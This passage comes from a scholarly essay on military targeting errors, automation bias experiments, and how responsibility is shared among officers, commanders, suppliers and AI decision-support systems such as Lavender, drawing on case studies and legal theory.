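| Barisha, 2019 | Not public | A vehicle that software had detected | Yes, formally | Apparently the ground commander | Yes, to detect the vehicle |
| Gaza, from 2023 | About 20 seconds, says one officer; the army says analysts examine each target | A marked name and a voice | Little in practice, according to officers | Lavender's training data and the threshold officers set | Yes |
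| Minab, 2026 | Not public | Apparently a file resting on an old database entry | Not public | The database entry | In preparing the target list, with no proven part in the error |

The time available ranged from seconds to hours, so haste cannot be the common cause. Machine learning played no part in three of the cases, and most of the people who gave the orders had the authority to refuse. But they rarely had an independent way to check the fact that mattered most. The lieutenant in Kuwait had no other source of information about friendly aircraft, Klein relied on one informant to tell him who was in the crowd, and the commander in Uruzgan depended on one pilot's reports. At Minab other sources existed, but apparently nobody consulted them. Too little is known about Barisha to say whether an independent check was possible there.

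All six cases are failures, however, and the same weakness may be common in strikes that go well. If commanders relied on a single source in nine of every ten strikes and this had no effect on the result, the chance of finding it in all six failures would still be about 53 per cent (0.9⁶). Cases in which somebody resisted a bad target are therefore more informative than another failure.

### Four explanations

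People have blamed such strikes on individual error, bad data, deliberate policy and the configuration of people and machines. Each explanation implies that a different change would have prevented the attack. For individual error, that change is a different officer in the same position; for bad data, a corrected record; and for policy, a different order from commanders. If the configuration was the cause, the same people with the same records and orders would have done better with a change in who could see what, who could speak to whom or who could refuse.

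Of these cases, individual error best explains the Kunduz airstrike, where Klein made a false report, but it doesn't explain why several officers misread the crowd in the same way. It may also explain part of what happened at Minab, if someone dismissed a clear and unusual warning about the school's entry. It explains the Tornado shootdown least well, because the crew followed their training.

Bad data explains Minab best. Smith (2025) writes in *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting* that the US military keeps targeting data in one electronic repository, the Modernized Integrated Database. A shared repository saves staff from reconciling rival lists, but its mistakes affect everyone who relies on it. Bad data doesn't explain Uruzgan, where the screeners had correctly reported that there were children and that the vehicles were driving away from the troops. In Gaza, it explains some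 of the misidentifications of men as militants, but not the bombing of families along with correctly identified militants.

Deliberate policy explains those families' deaths, since commanders decided how many civilians an attack could kill. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also emphasize policy. In a footnote, they say early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. They cite one press report for this, so the dispute over the 20 seconds remains open. The thresholds commanders set matter whether or not the early reports were right.

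Policy can also become stricter. AIN's *ISAF adopts UK air rules* (2009) reports that commanders in Britain's Royal Air Force saw the tighter NATO rules of July 2009 as bringing the force in Afghanistan into line with British practice. The Kunduz strike followed about two months later and the Uruzgan strike about seven months later. The new rules made the pilots at Kunduz hesitate and may have prevented other attacks that left no record, so the two strikes show only that stricter rules are not always enough.

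Configuration best explains the Tornado and Uruzgan cases. A working data link might have saved the airmen, and a direct line from the lawyer or the screeners to the ground commander would probably have saved the travellers. Configuration is also a strong second explanation for Minab, where the correction was stored in an unconnected system.

Such problems can also arise within a single target file. In Artificial Bureaucracy, Baker describes Jon Lindsay's study of special operations in Iraq. Lindsay found that once staff had put a target on a slide, the assumptions behind it became harder to question as the file grew. The organisation had more ways to build up a target than to check the quality of that work, and staff became reluctant to ask whether a target was really an enemy.

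A scholar could define configuration broadly enough to include the rival explanations. If Klein's temperament, the old database entry and the limit on civilian deaths all count as parts of the arrangement, configuration explains every case by definition. It is a distinct explanation only if it is limited to changes in how people and devices share tasks and information. Defined that way, it explains Kunduz and the casualty limits in Gaza poorly.

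No one can say what percentage of a strike was due to error, data, policy or configuration. At Uruzgan, a more cautious drone crew might have prevented the attack, and so might a better line of communication. If either change would have been enough, the attack depended on both the crew's conduct and the poor communication, and it can't be divided between them. It is more useful to ask which is easier to change, and which change would prevent more mistakes in future.

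### Experiments on deference to machine advice

Configuration could matter, for example, by making people defer to software. Psychologists use "automation bias" to mean relying too much on automated advice and "algorithm aversion" to mean rejecting good automated advice without justification. An experiment can test for both by giving many people the same task and varying only the advice.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence researcher Lauren Kahn did this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft were hidden.

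After giving an answer, participants usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In some rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

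Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those who knew somewhat more, and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they learn more about it. People also trusted a well-tested human more than a well-tested algorithm, but they trusted an algorithm still in testing more than a human still in training.

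But changing an answer can be reasonable. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25.

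| | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice, overall | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| After advice from AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| After advice from a human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| After advice from a well-tested source | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| After advice from a source still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates, 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets, but the ratio between the groups is similar. Whether the adviser was a machine made little difference to either group. The cadets, unlike the public, took account of how well tested the adviser was, as a commander would want.

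Kahn and colleagues also looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to identify the aircraft themselves. Members of the public followed wrong advice from AI in 9 per cent of these trials. The advice was wrong about half the time, so they must have followed roughly 18 per cent of the wrong recommendations.

The researchers think military education, including training in AI, may explain the cadets' better judgment, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation may be that the cadets needed less advice, since their practice scores showed they were much better at recognising the aircraft. The cadets also volunteered for a small course credit and took the survey three years after the public did. Changing answers less often is not necessarily better either, because half the advice was right.

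Real reviewers may defer more than these participants did. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a program succeed for months has more reason to trust it than someone who gets advice from an unfamiliar source ten times.

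The order of events also differed. Participants judged the aircraft themselves before they heard the advice, whereas Lavender's reviewers started from a name the program had already marked. Participants could also look at the wings again, but the voice check gave reviewers nothing comparable. The experiments measure whether people use evidence they have, but in several of the cases people never received the evidence.

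*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of other kinds of work. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses came in decision tasks. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the people, but when it was not, the combination did better than either alone.

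The comparison is with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, so this result does not mean that people did worse with AI than without it. It is still evidence against having a reviewer only repeat the software's task. If software is better at spotting vehicles in video, an officer who looks at the same video will sometimes overrule it wrongly. The officer is more likely to help by finding out something the software has no data on, such as who owns the vehicle.

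### British-led shifts and Australian refusals

There is some evidence that a different arrangement can give people real control. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia directed attacks on targets that appeared at short notice. British officers held some of its senior posts and led some shifts. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe of the US Air Force, a senior duty officer there, later wrote a study of this kind of targeting.

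According to Baker's summary, Fyfe found that American leaders pressed ahead, while British leaders went back over the risks and benefits before approving an attack. He credited the British with "a very positive dampening effect" on a sometimes chaotic pace. Many times, the British officer in charge kept the operation from moving too fast. There were no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage on British-led shifts.

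The British worked in the same centre during the same war, so their shifts are a better comparison than a different campaign would be. The officers also had the authority and the inclination to slow things down. Their control was substantial, even though the targets were urgent.

But the comparison has serious limits. Nobody assigned shifts at random, so the British may have received easier targets or quieter hours. Baker's summary also doesn't give the number of strikes. This matters because a shift that carries out n strikes without an incident could still have a true incident rate as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence, which is 3 per cent for 100 strikes. Some harm may also have gone unrecorded, because staff could not assess damage as fast as crews dropped bombs and sometimes assumed the results from pilots' reports.

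It is also unclear what made the difference. The British followed tighter rules of engagement, but Fyfe also mentioned their "more reserved, conservative personalities". If personality was decisive, his study supports the view that replacing an individual can change the outcome, but if the rules were decisive, an American officer working under them might have been just as careful. An armed force could try choosing shift leaders differently or changing the rules, but Fyfe's study does not show which would work.

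Australian pilots in the same war went further and refused to drop their bombs on about 40 missions, often because of the risk to civilians. One squadron leader said that the public had heard of a single pilot in a single incident, but "it was all of us several times". Australian staff checked every target the Americans proposed for them. The pilots followed Australian rules, and their own commanders sometimes encouraged them to refuse. The American pilots at Kunduz also had doubts, but nobody with authority backed them. A right to refuse is probably worth more when someone outside the hurried chain of command will defend the person who uses it.

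Anna Danielsson and Kristin Ljungkvist use the Australians' refusals to argue that scholars should pay more attention to human agency in targeting. They think writing about vast networks of people and machines can make it hard to notice where somebody made a choice, though they do not deny that devices matter. Drawing on the philosopher Theodore Schatzki, they treat targeting as a practice, a set of actions held together by shared skills, rules and goals. People exercise agency by keeping the practice going as well as by disrupting it.

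Most of their examples from 2003 concern people who kept the bombing going. When planners could not keep up, they began working around the clock. When troops urgently needed air support at night, crews sometimes attacked without legal review, and nobody woke the senior lawyer. Some aircrews disliked returning with unused bombs and looked for extra targets, although the campaign's stated aim was to choose targets for their wider effects. All these people made choices, but only the Australians chose to stop an attack.

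This usefully corrects the hope that more human agency will produce more restraint, and it helps explain why the same formal rules could lead to such different conduct. But Danielsson and Ljungkvist set out to classify these choices, not to explain them, and their framework does not predict who will refuse. They also rely mostly on published accounts and reports of lessons learned.

### King and Bode on whether AI shares agency

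The sociologist Anthony King offers a more direct challenge to STS. For *AI, Automation, and War*, he interviewed 123 insiders from the American, British and Israeli armed forces and the technology companies that work with them. According to the summary in Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*, King argues that AI gives commanders powerful tools for planning, targeting and cyber operations, mainly by improving what they know. In his view, it is neither replacing people nor joining them as an equal member of a team. King thinks the more important change is the growing part that technology companies play in military work.

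King argues that agency stays with the people who command. This fits much of what happened in Gaza, where officers chose the threshold and commanders set the number of permitted civilian deaths. When a man is killed because he borrowed a militant's phone, it is less obvious who chose to kill him. King could reply that an unguided bomb also kills people nobody chose, yet we do not say the bomb shared in the decision.

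Much of this disagreement is about the word "agency", but part of it is about evidence. If software only serves commanders' purposes, it should mainly affect how well they achieve their aims. If agency is distributed, the software should also change what they attempt. Israel's pursuit of tens of thousands of junior militants, which was impractical under the old procedure, is some evidence that agency is distributed. But the demand for more targets came from political and military leaders, as King would expect. His interviewees know the work well, though both officers and companies have reasons to describe their software as a tool under human control.

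King's objection to equal teams does not apply to the position of Ingvild Bode, who studied air-defence systems with Tom Watts. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that interaction with AI produces distributed agency, but that some ways of working leave more room for human choice than others. A program that sorts reports on request would leave more to people than one that recommends what to attack, especially if officers have little time to question its recommendation.

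Bode also criticises the common military practice of dividing work by listing what people and machines each do well. The lists treat these strengths as fixed, but giving a task to a machine changes what is left for the person, as it did for the Patriot crews who had to watch a screen for hours.

Her scale is illustrative and has no units. Researchers could add units by measuring how much results depend on each part. They might replace the reviewer and see how many of 100 decisions change, then bring back the original reviewer and change the software's threshold. If a new reviewer changes one decision and a new threshold changes 30, the reviewer contributes little. But a single scale would still hide differences between people, such as Lavender's reviewers and the officers who set its threshold.

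### Could better design repair control?

Engineers and military trainers can accept most of the criticism and still think the problem is fixable. They could improve displays, training and staffing, and have reviewers record an independent judgment before seeing the software's recommendation.

Kahn and colleagues cite research that found designs work best against automation bias when they make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A Navy officer quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Guns Don't Kill People and Neither Do Robots Yet* thinks soldiers who use Maven to decide on attacks should be trained as they would be for a weapons system.

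The design reply covers more than screens and training. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, put organisation and procedure first among their recommendations. Wilson and colleagues want designers to specify who takes part in a decision, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. STS scholars could agree with nearly all of this, since each of these elements is part of a configuration. But the design reply rejects the idea that nominal control is inevitable.

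Several of the cases support the design reply, because the missing communication links were routine to install and required no new theory of agency.

The harder problem is speed. A report quoted in the UK Defence Journal argues that legal reviews, technical checks and security protocols "by their nature slow down processes", even when software does part of the work. Some practitioners interviewed for the report doubted that rigorous safeguards were necessary, because enemies do not feel bound by them. If commanders share that view, they may remove a new check for the same reason they removed the old one.

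A larger workload can also cancel the benefit of a better interface. Suppose that 20 reviewers work eight hours a day and receive 960 targets, which gives them ten minutes for each. New software then does half of the work. If headquarters keeps the number of targets the same, reviewers gain five minutes per target to look for other evidence, but if it sends them 1,920 targets, they gain no extra time.

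Armed forces could find out which of these happens. In exercises, organisers could plant mistaken targets among valid ones, such as a school with an outdated military label, and count how many the reviewers stop. They would also have to count the valid targets that reviewers reject, because someone who refuses at random will stop a few mistakes by luck. A simple measure is

discernment = P(refuses, given a mistaken target) − P(refuses, given a valid target).

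A reviewer who refuses one target in ten at random scores 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. One who stops eight of ten mistaken targets and rejects nine of 90 valid ones scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

The organisers could then vary one condition at a time. If discernment rises when reviewers get more time, a separate source of evidence or protection for refusing, the flaw is repairable. If it rises only when different people do the reviewing, selection and training matter more than the configuration. If it improves in exercises but falls again whenever commanders want more targets, the flaw lies in how the organisation uses its tools. A binding limit on workload might fix that, but redesigning the screen would not. There would be good reason to call nominal control unavoidable for that kind of attack only if discernment stayed low under every workable combination of time, evidence and authority. This may be true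 of a missile seconds from a ship, but it is much less likely for a building that has been on file for years.

The mistakes have to be ones the organisers know about from outside the system. Baker describes Igloo White, an American operation in the Vietnam War in which computers used signals from some 20,000 sensors to predict where lorries would be on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 lorries. The CIA reported that the claims for one year exceeded the number of lorries believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. The system's output was the only measure of its success, so nobody using it could tell how badly it was doing.

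## Whether distributed agency weakens responsibility

Blaming a strike on how people and machines were arranged can sound like an excuse. The officer who approved the target can say that he saw only a label, the commander that he relied on the system, and the supplier that its software did not select the target. If all three are right, nobody in particular seems to be to blame.

Distributed agency made responsibility hard to assign before armies used AI. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS are autonomous weapon systems), by the international lawyer Marta Bo (2025), quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on this problem. The specialist who estimates civilian deaths may feel that the commander forced him to give an unrealistic figure. The commander trusts the figure and approves a strike because the estimate is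 within the permitted limit. If more civilians die than expected, the specialist can blame the commander, and the commander can blame the intelligence. Bo believes that agency in these systems is distributed, but she warns that AI could spread accountability so widely that it is "effectively erased".

The objection that distributed agency weakens responsibility is weaker if one person's blame does not reduce another's. If a factory owner locks the fire exit and a worker starts a fire by throwing a lit cigarette into a bin, each can be fully to blame for their own act. Describing agency as distributed explains how a strike came about but leaves open what each person ought to have done. Suchman, for one, wants law and politics to specify which people are responsible.

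People are usually to blame only if they knew enough, and were free enough, to act differently. A targeting process can give everyone a small task and an honest reason for not knowing the rest. Many blameless contributions may then add up to a wrongful death, and pointing out that responsibility can be shared does not help.

### The moral crumple zone

STS scholars reply that the usual way of assigning blame is already unfair. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Operators absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even if they had little control over what it did.

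One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, a relief valve then jammed open, and someone had left the valves to the backup supply closed two days earlier. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a headline. A presidential commission described systemic problems but also said that without human failures this would have been a minor incident.

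Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, one of whom wrongly raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped when the angle became extreme and came back whenever a pilot began to correct it. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had started replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. American rules also make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Elish writes that control has become distributed but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

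Promising a human in the loop can make a person responsible for a strike before anyone has established what that person will be able to see or refuse. B., the Israeli officer who called himself a stamp of approval, would be formally accountable for a choice largely determined by Lavender's threshold.

The pilots and plant operators made serious mistakes, so her examples show that blame was too narrow rather than undeserved. She also studied public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. Not every complex system has a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public blamed the computer. By then, nearly two years had passed since the first overdose, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to take the blame mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

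The military cases only partly fit her idea. After the Uruzgan strike, General McHale criticized the drone crew most harshly, but the officers reprimanded included battalion and brigade leaders. The Kunduz pilots lost rank, while the German defence ministry protected Colonel Klein. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado apparently faced no punishment. When armed forces investigate themselves, often in secret, they may hold no one responsible.

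### Heller and the idealised soldier

Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that opponents of these weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Psychologists have found that stress, lack of sleep and stereotypes badly distort judgment. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and another that it caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths there and in Iraq.

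Heller also denies that a machine decides to kill. It carries out targeting rules that people have given it, so when it kills, "a human has decided to kill". A programmer or operator who deliberately uses it to commit a war crime, or activates it knowing that one is virtually certain to follow, is as guilty as someone who used a rifle. Under some rules, recklessness is enough. Heller would have people certify before battle, when they have time to think, that a weapon can carry out a particular mission lawfully, instead of having them supervise it during the fighting.

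He accepts that some deaths would leave nobody to convict, but thinks this counts against autonomous weapons only if the responsibility gap is larger than with human soldiers. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle, honestly believing it to be an enemy tank, has committed no crime either.

"Larger" could mean two things here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians and courts can convict someone for ten of those deaths, while autonomous weapons wrongly kill 40 and courts can convict someone for one.

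| | Wrongful deaths | Deaths with nobody to convict | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Autonomous weapons | 40 | 39 | 97.5% |

The gap is smaller in number but larger as a share. If these were the only two options, it would be hard to prefer the first. But Heller himself says that accountability matters mainly because unpunished crimes encourage more crimes. If commanders learned that they faced almost no risk of conviction, they might use the weapons more carelessly, and the number of deaths might rise above 40.

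Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, one of two replies published in the *Harvard National Security Journal* that year, say that no critic's case depends on soldiers being good. In their view, flawed people made the law of war for other flawed people, on the assumption that whoever kills understands what killing means. They doubt that programming a weapon, when nobody can know exactly what it will attack, is the same as deciding to kill at the time of the attack. They add that the human who remains in the loop may have to authorise up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

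Bo objects to comparing human and machine error rates. Most armies combine people with software rather than replacing people. There are also no good statistics on how often people make targeting mistakes, so nobody knows what rate a machine would have to beat. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate. She cites the idea of a "forced error", a real human mistake that earlier parts of the system had made inevitable. The misreading of the water level at Three Mile Island came close to this. A tally would count it as a human error, although a proper gauge might have prevented it.

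She concludes that courts should treat such mistakes as errors of the whole human-machine system but still convict individuals. She expects them to focus less on people who meant to attack civilians and more on people who failed to supervise a system or took a foreseeable risk with it. It is still unclear when a programmer, or an official who reviewed the weapon's legality, could be guilty. When she wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

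Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that his argument is empirical, and that a state wanting to use an autonomous weapon would have to show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do in that kind of fighting. He concedes that Israel's use of Lavender and Habsora gives "significant cause for concern". But he argues that if a program's recommendations are accurate, a person who wrongly distrusts them may do harm. He also complains that his critics' faith in human beings is unfalsifiable.

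That complaint is fair to make about anyone who insists that only a human may decide to kill, but not about Bo, because researchers could check whether people's errors change when the software or the workload does. His rejoinder also doesn't answer her argument about criminal responsibility, since even a weapon that made half as many mistakes as soldiers do would make some, and somebody would still have to be held responsible for them.

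### Wood on weapons that extend a person's will

Nathan Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that a particular person can still be responsible for a weapon that acts without supervision. In his example, a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map. The available weapon finds tanks by radar, sound and vibration, and cannot reliably distinguish them from bulldozers. The soldier sends it at night, when construction crews are unlikely to be working, but it hits a bulldozer. Wood argues that the soldier controlled the weapon, much as someone who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade but not every fragment. The soldier chose the place, the time and the type of target, knew the weapon's weakness, and accepted the remaining risk.

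Wood calls this a "will-extending" system. He borrows a distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them. He thinks control over the policy loop is enough, as long as the person understands the weapon. The tactical director in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown would not meet this condition, because he apparently did not realise that "ready" would launch a missile. Much of the responsibility would then pass to those who trained him and put him in charge.

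He is more worried about decision-support systems, although a person approves every target. Because the program gives its recommendation first and seems better informed, its users may stop judging for themselves and become "cogs in a machine". He calls such systems "will-offloading". If he is right, someone who carefully launches an autonomous weapon may be more clearly responsible for a death than someone who approves a target on a screen, even though keeping a human in the loop is supposed to ensure the opposite.

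Lavender fits partly into each category. The officers who approved names seem to have offloaded their judgment, but those who set the threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths extended their will through the program and the approving officers. Wood answers this objection by arguing that the user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole attack in advance, whereas a decision-support system makes its recommendation before the person starts to judge. That is true of the person at the screen, but a commander who sets the threshold also acts in advance, so by Wood's reasoning, that commander would be responsible.

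Wood also assumes that users are competent and acting in good faith. His argument therefore shows that such users can remain responsible, but it is less useful against a commander who wants an excuse.

### Noll and the missing individual judgment

Lawyers assign responsibility by isolating what a person knew and intended. In *AI, Law and Human Responsibility* (2021), Gregor Noll, a professor of international law, argues that human and machine thinking can merge so thoroughly that nobody can tell whether the user intended to attack civilians. Without proof of intent there is no criminal liability, and the ban on attacking civilians becomes "toothless".

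In *Law's Ends*, Kendall (2019) explains the theory behind an earlier version of this argument. Law addresses people who can understand a command and answer for how they respond to it. No rule can fully specify how to apply another rule, so somebody has to judge. If a program takes over that judgment, the law addresses someone who no longer makes the decision.

Noll illustrates the difficulty with a story about a lawyer named Simon, whose company sells software that predicts court judgments. A migration court will use the software only if a lawyer certifies that its work is equivalent to a human's. Simon's boss tells him to state how many documents the program read, add a short summary and sign, because a long justification would make customers doubt the product. His signature would suggest that a lawyer had judged the matter, but it would not show how he reached his judgment.

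Noll's conclusion about intent is too sweeping. Courts infer intent from orders, warnings and conduct, and a record showing that a commander lowered a threshold after reading about its error rate could make his state of mind easier to prove. Intent was also hard to prove at Kunduz, where no software classified anyone. But Noll's worry applies to a reviewer who approves hundreds of names. If asked whether he intended to kill a particular civilian, the reviewer could truthfully say that he intended to kill whoever was on the list.

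Noll models his remedy on nineteenth-century German laws that made the operators of certain dangerous industries responsible for accidents without proof of intent or negligence. He would apply the same rule to sellers of AI whose workings nobody can reconstruct. Simon's boss would then want the long justification, because her company would bear the cost of a bad system. Nobody would have to separate human from machine thinking, but the rule would only make companies pay and would not convict anyone of a crime.

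### Duties from design to use

The Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), by the law professor Mitt Regan, proposes distributing accountability among the people who design, test, deploy and review a system, since none of them can control all of it. Regan uses the Vincennes shootdown as an example. The ship's display gave the airliner's altitude but not how fast it was changing, so sailors had to work out the rate by comparing readings during a battle. A systems engineer had suggested displaying the rate, but the designers did not adopt the idea.

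The approach has some official support. In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, Reed notes that the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) affirmed accountability for developing, deploying and using them as a guiding principle. She argues that there is still no mechanism for assigning it. In December 2024 a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI listed the stages of a system's life from "pre-design" to decommissioning, including sale and procurement.

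Distributing accountability could easily bring the excuse back, with each person blaming the next stage. To prevent this, an armed force would have to name in advance who holds each duty, limit that duty to what the person could know and change, and record what they decided. Whoever rejected the engineer's suggestion should have to explain why, but it would be unreasonable to hold that person guilty of 290 deaths.

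### One strike under three schemes

In a hypothetical case, an army buys a program to find vans carrying rockets. The supplier knows that the program sometimes mistakes water tanks for launchers but leaves this out of the manual. The purchasing official accepts tests done in a desert and orders none in the farming district where the army will fight.

When targets run short, the commander lowers the score at which the program proposes an attack. An adviser warns him that one proposal in 20 is now wrong and that reviewers reject almost none. He keeps the lower score and demands 80 decisions an hour. An officer sees a high score and a blurred picture that seems to match it, and approves a strike after 45 seconds. The strike kills six members of a family bringing water home.

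Under the first scheme, whoever approves a strike answers for it, and nobody else has to explain anything. The officer honestly believed that the van carried rockets, so he did not intend to attack civilians and has probably committed no war crime. His superiors could still discipline him for carelessness, which would make him the moral crumple zone.

The second scheme makes the commander answerable. But under the doctrine of command responsibility, as *War Torts* sets it out, a superior is liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crimes. If the officer committed no crime, the commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one.

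A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the commander was at fault himself. If one approved strike in 20 is mistaken and the mistakes are independent, then over 100 strikes

P(at least one mistaken strike) = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

The commander could be almost certain that his orders would lead to a mistaken attack, though he could not know which attack it would be. That alone cannot make him a criminal, because any army that fights for long enough will make mistakes. The case against him is that he knew the risk, could have reduced it by restoring the old score or slowing the pace, and chose not to. He might be guilty where recklessness is enough for a war crime. A court that requires intent or knowledge would probably not convict him, though his superiors could still remove him.

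The third scheme gives each person a separate duty. Much of it would need new law or new contracts.

| Who | If the approving officer answers | If the commander answers | If duties cover the system's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Possible discipline, probably no crime | Nothing further | Any doubt he could have raised in 45 seconds |
| Commander | Nothing | His own recklessness, if a court can prove it | The lower score, the pace and the ignored warning |
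| Purchasing official | Nothing | Nothing | Buying the program without local tests |
| Supplier | Nothing | Nothing | Hiding the fault, and compensation for the family |

The third scheme need not excuse the officer. If the picture had clearly shown children climbing into the van and he had approved the strike anyway, he would be guilty whatever the supplier had hidden. If the supplier had disclosed the fault and the commander had kept the warning from his reviewers, the commander would bear more of the blame and the supplier less. Agency is distributed in all these versions, but blame depends on what each person knew and did.

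The third scheme also fits the STS account best, because it holds responsible the people who arranged for the officer to have 45 seconds. But it would be hard to enforce, because the supplier and the purchasing official would escape responsibility as long as the army kept the program's part in the strike secret. Barakat, for example, had no reason to seek compensation from Maven's makers while Maven's part in the Barisha attack was secret.
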